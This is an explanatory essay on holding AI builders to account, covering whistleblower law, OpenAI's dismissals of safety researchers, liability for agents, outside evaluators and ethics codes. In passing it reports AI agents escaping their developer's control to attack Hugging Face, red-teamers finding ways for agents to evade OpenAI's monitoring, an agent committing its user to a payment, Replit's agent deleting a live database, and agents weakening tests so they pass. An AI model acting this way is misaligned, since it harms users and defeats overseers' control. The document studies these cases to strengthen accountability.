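The law's critics object most strongly to its threshold for harm. On LawAI's reading, a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't be serious enough to report, whereas New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. A threshold is of some use because officials can't investigate every complaint about a product, but a state can choose which reports to investigate first and still bar companies from firing the people who send the others.

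The threshold would have been a problem for anyone who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face. The agents escaped their developer's control and broke into another company's servers, so their conduct fits the list. But the attack apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so a safety researcher who warned of it in advance would have needed good reason to believe it could turn out far worse than it did.

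### Channels and remedies

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must give covered employees a way to report concerns internally and anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors don't receive reports in which they are accused.

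If this system had existed at Morton Thiokol, Roger Boisjoly's memo about the shuttle's seals would have reached the board within three months. It wouldn't have helped with the argument on the night before the launch, and a quarterly report is slow for a company that releases a new model every few weeks.

An engineer who reports anonymously may still be identified. If only six people saw a failed test, a manager can often guess which of them reported it, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to find out. An employee can use the internal channel in good faith, but has a retaliation claim under SB 53 only if they had "reasonable cause" to believe what they reported. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim if their name comes out and the company retaliates.

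The rules of evidence favour the employee. A fired employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the firing would frighten other employees into silence. It can also award legal fees to an employee who wins.

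The financial penalties are much weaker. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. LawAI expects the threat of a lawsuit to deter companies more, since an employee who sues could win damages. Luskin is less confident because SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or compensation. Luskin also notes that the law lets companies require private arbitration. California's courts also let employees sue when a firing violates public policy, and Luskin thinks this older remedy gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's high thresholds.

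None of these protections clearly covers an engineer who goes to a newspaper, even when the danger is imminent.

### An engineer outside the safety team

Suppose a large AI developer is about to release an agent that renews prescriptions for clinics. An engineer who works on its interface, not on safety, finds that it drops a medicine from one renewal in 10,000. The company expects ten million renewals a year, so about 1,000 patients would miss a medicine. If one in 50 of them died as a result, 20 people a year would die. These figures are invented. The engineer reports the problem to their manager, who replies that human clerks make mistakes too.

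SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger doesn't cover this engineer, for three reasons. The engineer isn't responsible for critical safety risks. The expected deaths are below the threshold, and even if the agent seriously harmed more than 50 people, it would do so in separate incidents rather than one. Finally, leaving out a medicine by mistake isn't one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists.

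The engineer's best chance of protection is to find a law the company has broken. If the company advertises that the agent "never misses a medicine", the engineer probably has reasonable cause to believe the advertisement is deceptive, and could report it to a supervisor or a government agency under the Labor Code. The release might also violate rules on medical devices. But if the company says nothing about accuracy and no medical rule applies, the same engineer with the same test results has much less protection, even though the danger to patients is the same.

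An engineer in this position should talk to an employment lawyer before sending anything outside the company. The lawyer can identify which law the company may be breaking and which agency enforces it. Whether the engineer has any protection could depend on those details.

### The federal bill

The main federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect this engineer more directly. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect reports of a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill would apply to anyone who pays people for work, not only companies that train the largest models, and would cover contractors and former employees.

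Whistleblowers could report to their superiors, regulators, law enforcement or Congress. Those who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department hadn't decided it within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, along with double back pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

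The words "substantial and specific" would exclude some warnings. The prescription engineer has a failure rate and an estimate of deaths, which should be enough. Jacob Coxon's complaint that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" might not be specific enough. Sayidali and colleagues say courts have applied the phrase "substantial and specific" to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

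Read literally, the bill's definition covers a failure to respond to a danger, so the first engineer to report a danger might not be protected, because no one has failed to respond yet. A sensible court would probably protect the first warning too, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

The bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labour, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to its chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The House approved its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Congress was still weighing the defence bill's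 contents on 3 December (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026), so the amendment did not yet protect anyone.

### Reports under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. Since August 2026, that has included breaches of the AI Act. The table compares the directive with the two American approaches.

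| | California | US Senate bill | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Not law | In force, through national laws |
| Contractors | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Dangers that break no law | Only catastrophic ones, and only for some employees | Covered if substantial and specific | Generally not covered |
| Going to the press | Not clearly protected | Not protected | Protected under some conditions |

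The directive's protections are broadest in who can report and how. They cover trainees, job applicants and former workers. LawAI notes that they also cover family members, which would matter in San Francisco, where both spouses often work in AI. People can go public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent danger, or if the authorities don't act in time.

Protection under the directive still depends on lawbreaking, although this matters less when the law requires companies to manage risk. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer that ignores one may be committing a breach. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so an engineer who reports that a hiring agent lacks the human oversight those rules require may not be reporting a breach until they take effect.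 The directive may also offer little protection to an engineer in San Francisco whose contract is under Californian law.

### What companies promise

Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI published a *Raising Concerns Policy* in 2024 and has said that the policy protects employees' right to make "protected disclosures". That is a legal term, so the promise may be no broader than the law. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let people report violations of the policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. The last promise goes further than SB 53, which doesn't clearly protect public statements.

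A company can also change its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rolled back its promise to pause training. SB 53 offers one way to make such promises firmer. It requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company included its promise not to retaliate in that framework, it could be fined up to a hundred times the ordinary amount for breaking it.

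Policies should state what engineers may do, as well as forbid retaliation. An engineer who knows that retaliation is forbidden may still decide not to call an outside evaluator if it's unclear whether the call would count as raising a concern or leaking a secret.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation found that the researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it.

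The three gave their own account about a week later, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Their cases differ considerably:

- Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The letter describes Korbak as trying to follow policies that the company was still developing as the investigation went on.
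- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to the letter, Balesni kept managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. The letter says that Wang asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do, then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes.

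All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's new model designs to the press.

OpenAI replied that the three had violated "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. Korbak said on X that OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

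Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers describe their own conduct, and OpenAI has published no evidence for its version. An employer may have good reasons not to discuss former staff in detail, such as their privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. But OpenAI could publish the rules on outside contacts that applied in August without revealing anything about the three. That would show whether its policies were as clear as it says.

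The law would probably not have protected the outside conversations even if the letter is true. All three worked on safety, so they were probably covered employees under SB 53, but it protects reports to authorities, managers and certain colleagues, not to METR. The federal bill has the same gap. The researchers would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for a warning they gave inside the company.

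This is a serious weakness in both laws, because outside evaluators found much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack, and they depend on employees answering their questions frankly. Lawmakers could protect employees' answers to any evaluator the company has invited. The company would still choose whom to invite.

The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and not to use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. OpenAI has at least continued to work with METR. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements for METR and three other organisations to work inside the company.

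Another firing shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who recount the case, say almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. The timing is suspicious, but a dismissal for misconduct could have come at the same time. SB 53's rules of evidence were designed for this kind of dispute, but they may not have applied, because harm to children through a chat product wouldn't usually count as a catastrophic risk.

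### Employers' case for confidentiality

Employers have legitimate reasons to keep information confidential. Leaks can expose customers' private messages, as well as security weaknesses and trade secrets that a company may fairly leave out of a system card. Even the three dismissed researchers agree that leaks can damage safety work, writing that the press story about OpenAI's model designs undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

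Employers also worry that an underperforming employee could make a safety complaint to avoid dismissal. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing companies to discipline people for unrelated conduct while a case continues. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, advises companies to update their whistleblower policies whether or not the federal bill passes. A company that records its reasons for discipline at the time will find it easier to defend a justified dismissal.

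These are good arguments against letting every employee publish anything, but they are much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law and directs officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing a report to other parts of government. The "Right to Warn" signers also accepted that companies may protect trade secrets.

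A confidential report is useful only if the recipient can act on it. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. It recommends that the state's agencies first get access to experts who can judge whether a report describes a real danger.

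## Who holds builders to account, and does it change their conduct?

California's officials can receive a confidential report about a dangerous agent, but they may have no power to act on it. Professional societies can punish individual engineers, but at most by revoking their membership. Courts and regulators can impose much larger penalties, but these fall almost entirely on companies. An engineer who ignores a failed test therefore has little to fear from anyone except an employer. Codes of ethics are supposed to guide engineers without the threat of punishment, but experiments suggest that reading one does little by itself to change what developers say they would do.

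### Expulsion from a society

ACM investigates complaints that a member has broken its Code, but a complaint must normally arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. People may not discover an agent's faults until after that deadline. If an engineer hid a failed test in January and customers began losing files in September, ACM would take up the case only if the chair of its ethics committee made an exception.

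ACM's sanctions range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include suspension and bans from its conferences or publications. If a case goes to a hearing before ACM's Council, three-quarters of all Council members must vote for the sanction. ACM keeps most of the proceedings confidential, so other engineers seldom learn what it punishes.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which has about 100,000 members, rarely punishes anyone under its Code of Ethics. According to its magazine, Communications of the ACM, it received between five and ten complaints a year under the Code in the years after 2018, and only two to five of them merited investigation. It received roughly 100 complaints a year about publications, for offences such as plagiarism, so members were far more likely to face a complaint about a paper than about a product.

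The bylaws of IEEE (2022) allow similar penalties, including censure, suspension and expulsion. These can hurt a university researcher, who needs to publish, but an engineer at a software company can keep working there after being expelled from both societies.

Lawyers risk more personally than software engineers do. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a case that Yao discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending it after others questioned whether the decisions existed. The court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. It could punish the lawyers personally because they answer to the courts where they practise, while software engineers answer to no similar body.

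### The licence that few people wanted

Most American software engineers do not need a licence. States generally require one from engineers who offer their services to the public, and many exempt people who work on their own employer's products.

Engineering societies tried to introduce licensing for software engineers. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license them, according to NSPE (2018), but there was no software engineering exam until 2013. Before then, candidates who needed an exam had to take one in another branch of engineering. NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas licensing board developed the software engineering exam together.

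The American licensing exam for software engineers attracted 81 candidates in total across its first five sittings, and only 19 people registered for the one in April 2018. NCEES, which runs American engineering exams, discontinued the exam after April 2019.

This is good evidence that software engineers won't seek a licence they don't need, but much weaker evidence about a compulsory one. Few people would sit the bar exam either if they could practise law without it.

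### Proposals to license AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has made the most detailed case for compulsory licensing. Sharma (2025) proposes that only licensed engineers should be allowed to build commercial AI products. Engineers would complete standard training, prove their competence, and follow technical and ethical rules written by their profession. Tribunals of their peers would investigate complaints, and engineers who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood.

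Sharma's main example is the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some in under four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and judged none ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. Sharma thinks engineers would have hesitated to sell such tools if those errors had counted as malpractice.

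A licence could also help engineers resist their managers. In an interview for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), Sharma said that professional standards would let engineers refuse an order without having to resign. Michael Davis's argument about engineers supporting one another is similar, but licensing would add a penalty for engineers who break the standards. A manager who wanted to release an agent without a safeguard would have to find a licensed engineer willing to risk their career.

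The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care, because the field is young and its members disagree about standards. Sharma replies that these are the reasons to create a profession, which would push engineers to agree. That may be right in the long run, but a tribunal can't fairly end someone's career for breaking a rule that nobody had written. It would be fairer to start with a few rules that most engineers already accept, such as never letting an agent delete live data without a backup.

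A profession that controls entry can also use its power to keep prices up, as NSPE did when it banned competitive bidding. Sharma acknowledges the danger and recommends ways to reduce it.

The rule would also miss some agents. A licence for commercial products wouldn't necessarily cover a free agent like OpenClaw, and coding agents now let people with no training build agents of their own. NSPE instead wants licensing standards to apply to people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety. That would clearly include the people who build an agent that controls a city's water supply, whether or not anyone sold it, but probably not those who build the agent that tidies customer lists.

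Sharma told Gosier that a profession can't be created quickly by passing a law, and that engineers first need to be able to meet and share information freely. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers for allegedly sharing information with an outside group suggests how hard that could be.

### Suing over an unwanted payment

A court can make a builder lose far more than a professional society can. One agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs at Davos while its user slept, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros. Suppose he sued the company that built the agent for that amount.

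In a negligence claim, he would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused a loss of a kind it should have foreseen. American courts sometimes decide what care was reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss.

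Suppose the company's agents commit users to 2,000 payments a year, and users would have refused ten of them. If each unwanted payment costs the user $4,000, the expected loss is $40,000 a year. A confirmation box might cost $3,000 to build. If each confirmation took ten seconds, all 2,000 would take users less than six hours in total. On these invented figures, leaving out the box was clearly negligent.

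The negligence claim could still fail because American courts are often reluctant to award damages when someone has lost only money. They tend to leave such losses to contract law, and the company probably wrote its terms of service to limit what it owes.

Product liability makes a seller responsible for harm from a defective product, sometimes even if the seller took every care. In design cases, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, and a confirmation box is an obvious alternative. But product liability has a similar limit, because it usually covers only injury or damage to property other than the product itself. The Davos user would probably lose for that reason, while someone who fell ill after an agent ordered the wrong medicine would have a much stronger case.

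American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's death.

The engineers who left out the confirmation box would probably pay nothing. A claimant can sue an employee for carelessness, but the employer is also liable for what its staff do at work and has more money. California also requires employers to cover most losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. Self-employed engineers who sell agents don't have this protection, so they may face more personal legal risk than the head of a large team.

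### "The agent did it"

In California, a company can no longer defend itself against a lawsuit by arguing that the agent chose to buy the sponsorship by itself. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

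Because the law includes the word "used", it restricts users' excuses as well as builders'. If the Davos organisers sued the user in California for the unpaid sponsorship, he couldn't defend himself merely by saying that the agent had acted on its own. He could still argue that he never authorised it to spend money.

AB 316 leaves every other defence open. A company can argue that its agent didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. Foreseeability will probably be the hardest of these to settle, because it depends on how broadly the court describes the accident. The law also creates no new right to sue. Unions supported the bill and business groups such as TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*. The law's practical effect may still be modest, since a judge might well have rejected the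 defence it bars anyway.

### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, which is a matter of dispute in American law. A maker that keeps control of a product through updates can be liable for defects that appear after the sale. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective. This could greatly help people harmed by agents, because the company usually holds the only record of what the agent did.

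The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the Davos user either. If an agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim. The directive wouldn't help a company whose live database was wiped by an agent, as Replit's agent did, because the data was for business and because only individuals can claim. The company and the Davos user may still have rights under a contract or national negligence law.

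The directive does not cover free open-source software that its developer supplies without any commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives an agent away is therefore unlikely to be liable under it, but one who charges for the same agent may be liable as its manufacturer.

A directive takes effect through national laws that each member state has to pass. If a government misses the deadline, people suing a company may have to rely on that country's older rules until it passes the new law.

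### A "Reasonable Agent"

Yao proposes a way to decide such cases without treating the agent as either a tool or a person. A client generally isn't liable for an independent contractor's careless methods, because the client chose only the goal. The Davos user also chose a goal and left the methods to the agent. Yao concludes that responsibility should usually move to the developer or deployer who let the agent make commitments without limits, though a user who knowingly gave it blanket authority to pay would share the fault.

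Comparing an AI agent to a contractor helps explain why the user isn't liable, but it doesn't explain as well why the developer is. A human contractor pays for their own mistakes, but an agent has no money. Yao addresses this by comparing the developer to a firm that gives a contractor dangerous tools and sets no limits on their use.

A court would use the agent's log to determine whether a person had set a goal, whether the agent's recorded steps led from that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary without asking. An act would count as high-risk if it can't be undone, affects other people or has legal consequences. The sponsorship followed from the goal of getting into Davos, but the agent should have asked first.

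Yao then sets out what a "Reasonable Agent" must have for its developer to have taken due care.

| Requirement | In the Davos case | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before high-risk acts | The agent shows the price and waits for a yes | Users get used to clicking yes |
| Openness about uncertainty | It says that it can't tell whether a meeting is possible without a sponsorship | Users ignore long warnings |
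| Regular checks against the user's goal | It asks whether a sponsorship is still what the user wants | The checks cost time and money |
| Tamper-evident logs | It records every message and approval | The company that keeps the log may be the one on trial |

To deal with the last problem, Yao would let courts treat missing or incomplete logs as evidence against whoever controlled them.

Judges can check for these features without understanding how the model works, which is the standard's main advantage. But a feature can be present but useless, so courts should also look for evidence that people read what they confirm. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard in court or in experiments.

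Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask permission before some technical steps, such as running a command. Yao objects that these steps aren't always the ones that matter legally, such as publishing a claim about a real person. Moving the confirmation to those points would often take little work.

Insurers might enforce such a standard before courts do. Yao notes that insurers have begun to sell AI liability cover, and suggests lower premiums for companies whose agents have these safeguards. A company that left one out would then pay more every year, instead of only after an accident, though its engineers would learn of this only through a request from the finance department.

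### What SB 53 requires of companies

Regulators can also act before anyone is hurt. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and places duties on the companies that train the most powerful models. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyses the bill as it stood shortly before the governor signed it.

Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models and respond to incidents. They must follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which is useful because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

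The law doesn't specify how good a framework has to be. A company can be fined for breaking its own promises, so its lawyers have a reason to advise promising less. A company that commits to testing every model for three months takes a legal risk that a company with a vague framework avoids.

With each new model, a developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part. The report can form part of a system card. But a customer could not learn from the required information how often an agent merges the wrong records.

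Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These deadlines are much shorter than the months it took OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

They might not have applied to that breach. Most incidents on the law's list count only if they caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might fit that description, but the Medicare breach and the false tip to the Philadelphia police probably don't. The people affected still had good reason to want to know.

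The public will learn little about the incidents that companies report. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Until then, outsiders can hardly judge whether the law has changed what companies do.

An earlier version of the bill set the maximum fine at $10 million per violation. The $1 million that replaced it is about 18 hours' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The company pays the fine, not the engineer who wrote the misleading report. A company has a defence if it made a false statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

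Late changes to the bill removed a requirement that these companies undergo independent audits starting in 2030, so outsiders can examine them closely only if the companies agree.

### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving outside evaluators more access in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

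In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay is reasonable if it gives the company time to fix a weakness that attackers could use. It does more harm if the company releases a model before the report on it comes out.

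Comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its power. Examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR can only publish its findings, and it needs the company's continued consent to have any. Even narrow redactions can matter. Anthropic's removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its October assessment.

Still, one of METR's investigations offers perhaps the best evidence that outside scrutiny changes conduct. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the investigation began. A model learns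 by trial and error in these runs, so they are an obvious place for unexpected behaviour to appear.

OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). Employees had warned executives about weak monitoring months earlier, apparently without result. Outside scrutiny doesn't fully explain the change, because the Hugging Face attack had also happened by then and Congress was pressuring the company. But METR had identified a specific gap, and readers can check whether OpenAI says it has closed that gap.

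Evaluators report a company's faults without naming its engineers. This may be an advantage, because engineers are more likely to answer an evaluator's questions frankly if the answers can't end their careers. The dismissals at OpenAI have already given them reason to worry.

### An experiment with the ACM Code

If so few sanctions reach engineers, codes of ethics have to work mainly by persuasion. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the ACM's code influences ethical decisions.

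The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and modelled the experiment on an earlier study of ethical behaviour. They told one group, but not the control group, to consider the ACM Code. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios about dilemmas in software work and said what they would do. The groups' answers did not differ significantly. Murphy-Hill told NC State, the researchers' university, that keeping the Code up to date was still admirable, but that the profession now had to ask what else would promote ethical behaviour.

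The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If each scenario had a yes-or-no answer and the groups were equal in size, it would have missed a rise from 50% to 60% on any one scenario about three times in four. Because it tested 11 scenarios, it is unlikely to have missed a large effect on most of them, but it could have missed a useful effect on a few.

The participants also only said what they would do, with no manager waiting or release date to meet. This could have hidden an effect in either direction, because people may give the respectable answer to a hypothetical question whether or not they have just read a code of ethics.

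The experiment also did not test Davis's idea that a code helps engineers because their colleagues follow it too. Each participant read a document before filling in a survey, which did not give them colleagues who followed the same code. The result is therefore strong evidence that giving new employees a code will not change their behavior, but weak evidence against a code that a whole team has agreed to enforce.

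*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several studies besides McNamara and colleagues' that support the view that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. One likely reason, which *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) takes from earlier research, is that codes often don't tell people what to do. An instruction to "avoid harm", for example, doesn't help an engineer decide whether an agent should need approval to spend $20 or $200.

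A larger experiment outside software also casts doubt on moral reminders. In a 2008 study, Mazar, Amir and Ariely found that people cheated less on a paid puzzle task after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with 4,674 people in 19 laboratories. Those who tried to recall the commandments claimed to have solved slightly more puzzles, on average, than those who tried to recall books they had read, so the reminder did not measurably reduce cheating.

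News stories may influence engineers' conduct more than principles do. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software research, notes that McNamara and colleagues' data also show that participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The comparison included few people, and those who follow such stories may have been more careful to begin with. Still, before deciding what its own agent may delete, a team could spend ten minutes discussing how Replit's agent wiped a live database.

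### Training and checklists

The evidence for ethics training is somewhat better than the evidence for reading a code of ethics. Watts, Medeiros and colleagues (2017) combined 66 studies of ethics courses in the sciences, with about 10,000 participants, and found moderate benefits. But the studies mostly measured what people knew or how they handled written cases. A course can teach someone to recognise a dangerous release without making it easier for them to stop it. David Gray Widder's interviews with software workers suggest that lack of power is often the bigger obstacle, and the obstacle the agent developers at IBM named most often was engineering cost.

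The best evidence on checklists comes from surgery. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a short safety checklist. Five years later, Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pushed hospitals to adopt one. The death rate there fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

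Nobody knows exactly why the results differ. Deaths were already rarer in Ontario, so there was less room to improve. Hospitals that choose a checklist and train staff to use it may also gain more than hospitals that are required to adopt one. If that is right, a regulator that makes every company fill in the same form for its agents should expect a smaller benefit than enthusiasts report.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 people from 12 technology companies. Participants thought it could give worried employees a recognised occasion to raise a problem, but feared colleagues would treat a complicated issue as a box to tick. The researchers didn't measure whether the checklist made any product fairer. It could still plausibly help people speak up, because an engineer who asks "who can undo this?" as part of a checklist doesn't have to accuse anyone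 of carelessness.

### Working through an agent

All of this depends on engineers noticing ethical choices when they make them. They may notice fewer as agents write more of the code. Cheong and colleagues ask whether long reliance on coding agents makes developers less able or less willing to recognise ethical problems. They borrow the term "ethical fading" for the way people can stop seeing that a decision has a moral side.

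They propose the question for research but don't test it. A test could give two groups of developers the same feature to build, one group with a coding agent and one without, and count how many in each group notice that the specification calls for keeping personal data forever. A fair test would also have to allow for the possibility that agents help, since an agent that asks "how long should I keep these addresses?" may draw attention to a choice that a busy programmer would have made without thinking.

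The way people give instructions to a machine seems to affect how honest they are. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead had a machine report the rolls and set its goal on a dial between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% chose full honesty. Turning a dial towards profit probably feels less like lying than typing a false number.

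Those participants knew they would gain from cheating, so the study didn't test whether people fail to notice it. But it is still a warning for anyone who tells a coding agent to "make the tests pass". An agent can do that by fixing the program or by weakening the tests, even if the developer never asks it to weaken them. Cheong and colleagues advise teams to watch for changes to tests, back up written instructions with automatic checks, and decide in advance which choices an agent must refer to a person.

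Their last piece of advice is to record who approved each change. This would let a manager or a court trace a harmful change to a particular developer, which few of the sanctions on companies make possible. Blaming that developer could be unfair if they had to approve hundreds of changes a day and had no time to read them. The record should therefore also show how much each person had to review and who set that workload.
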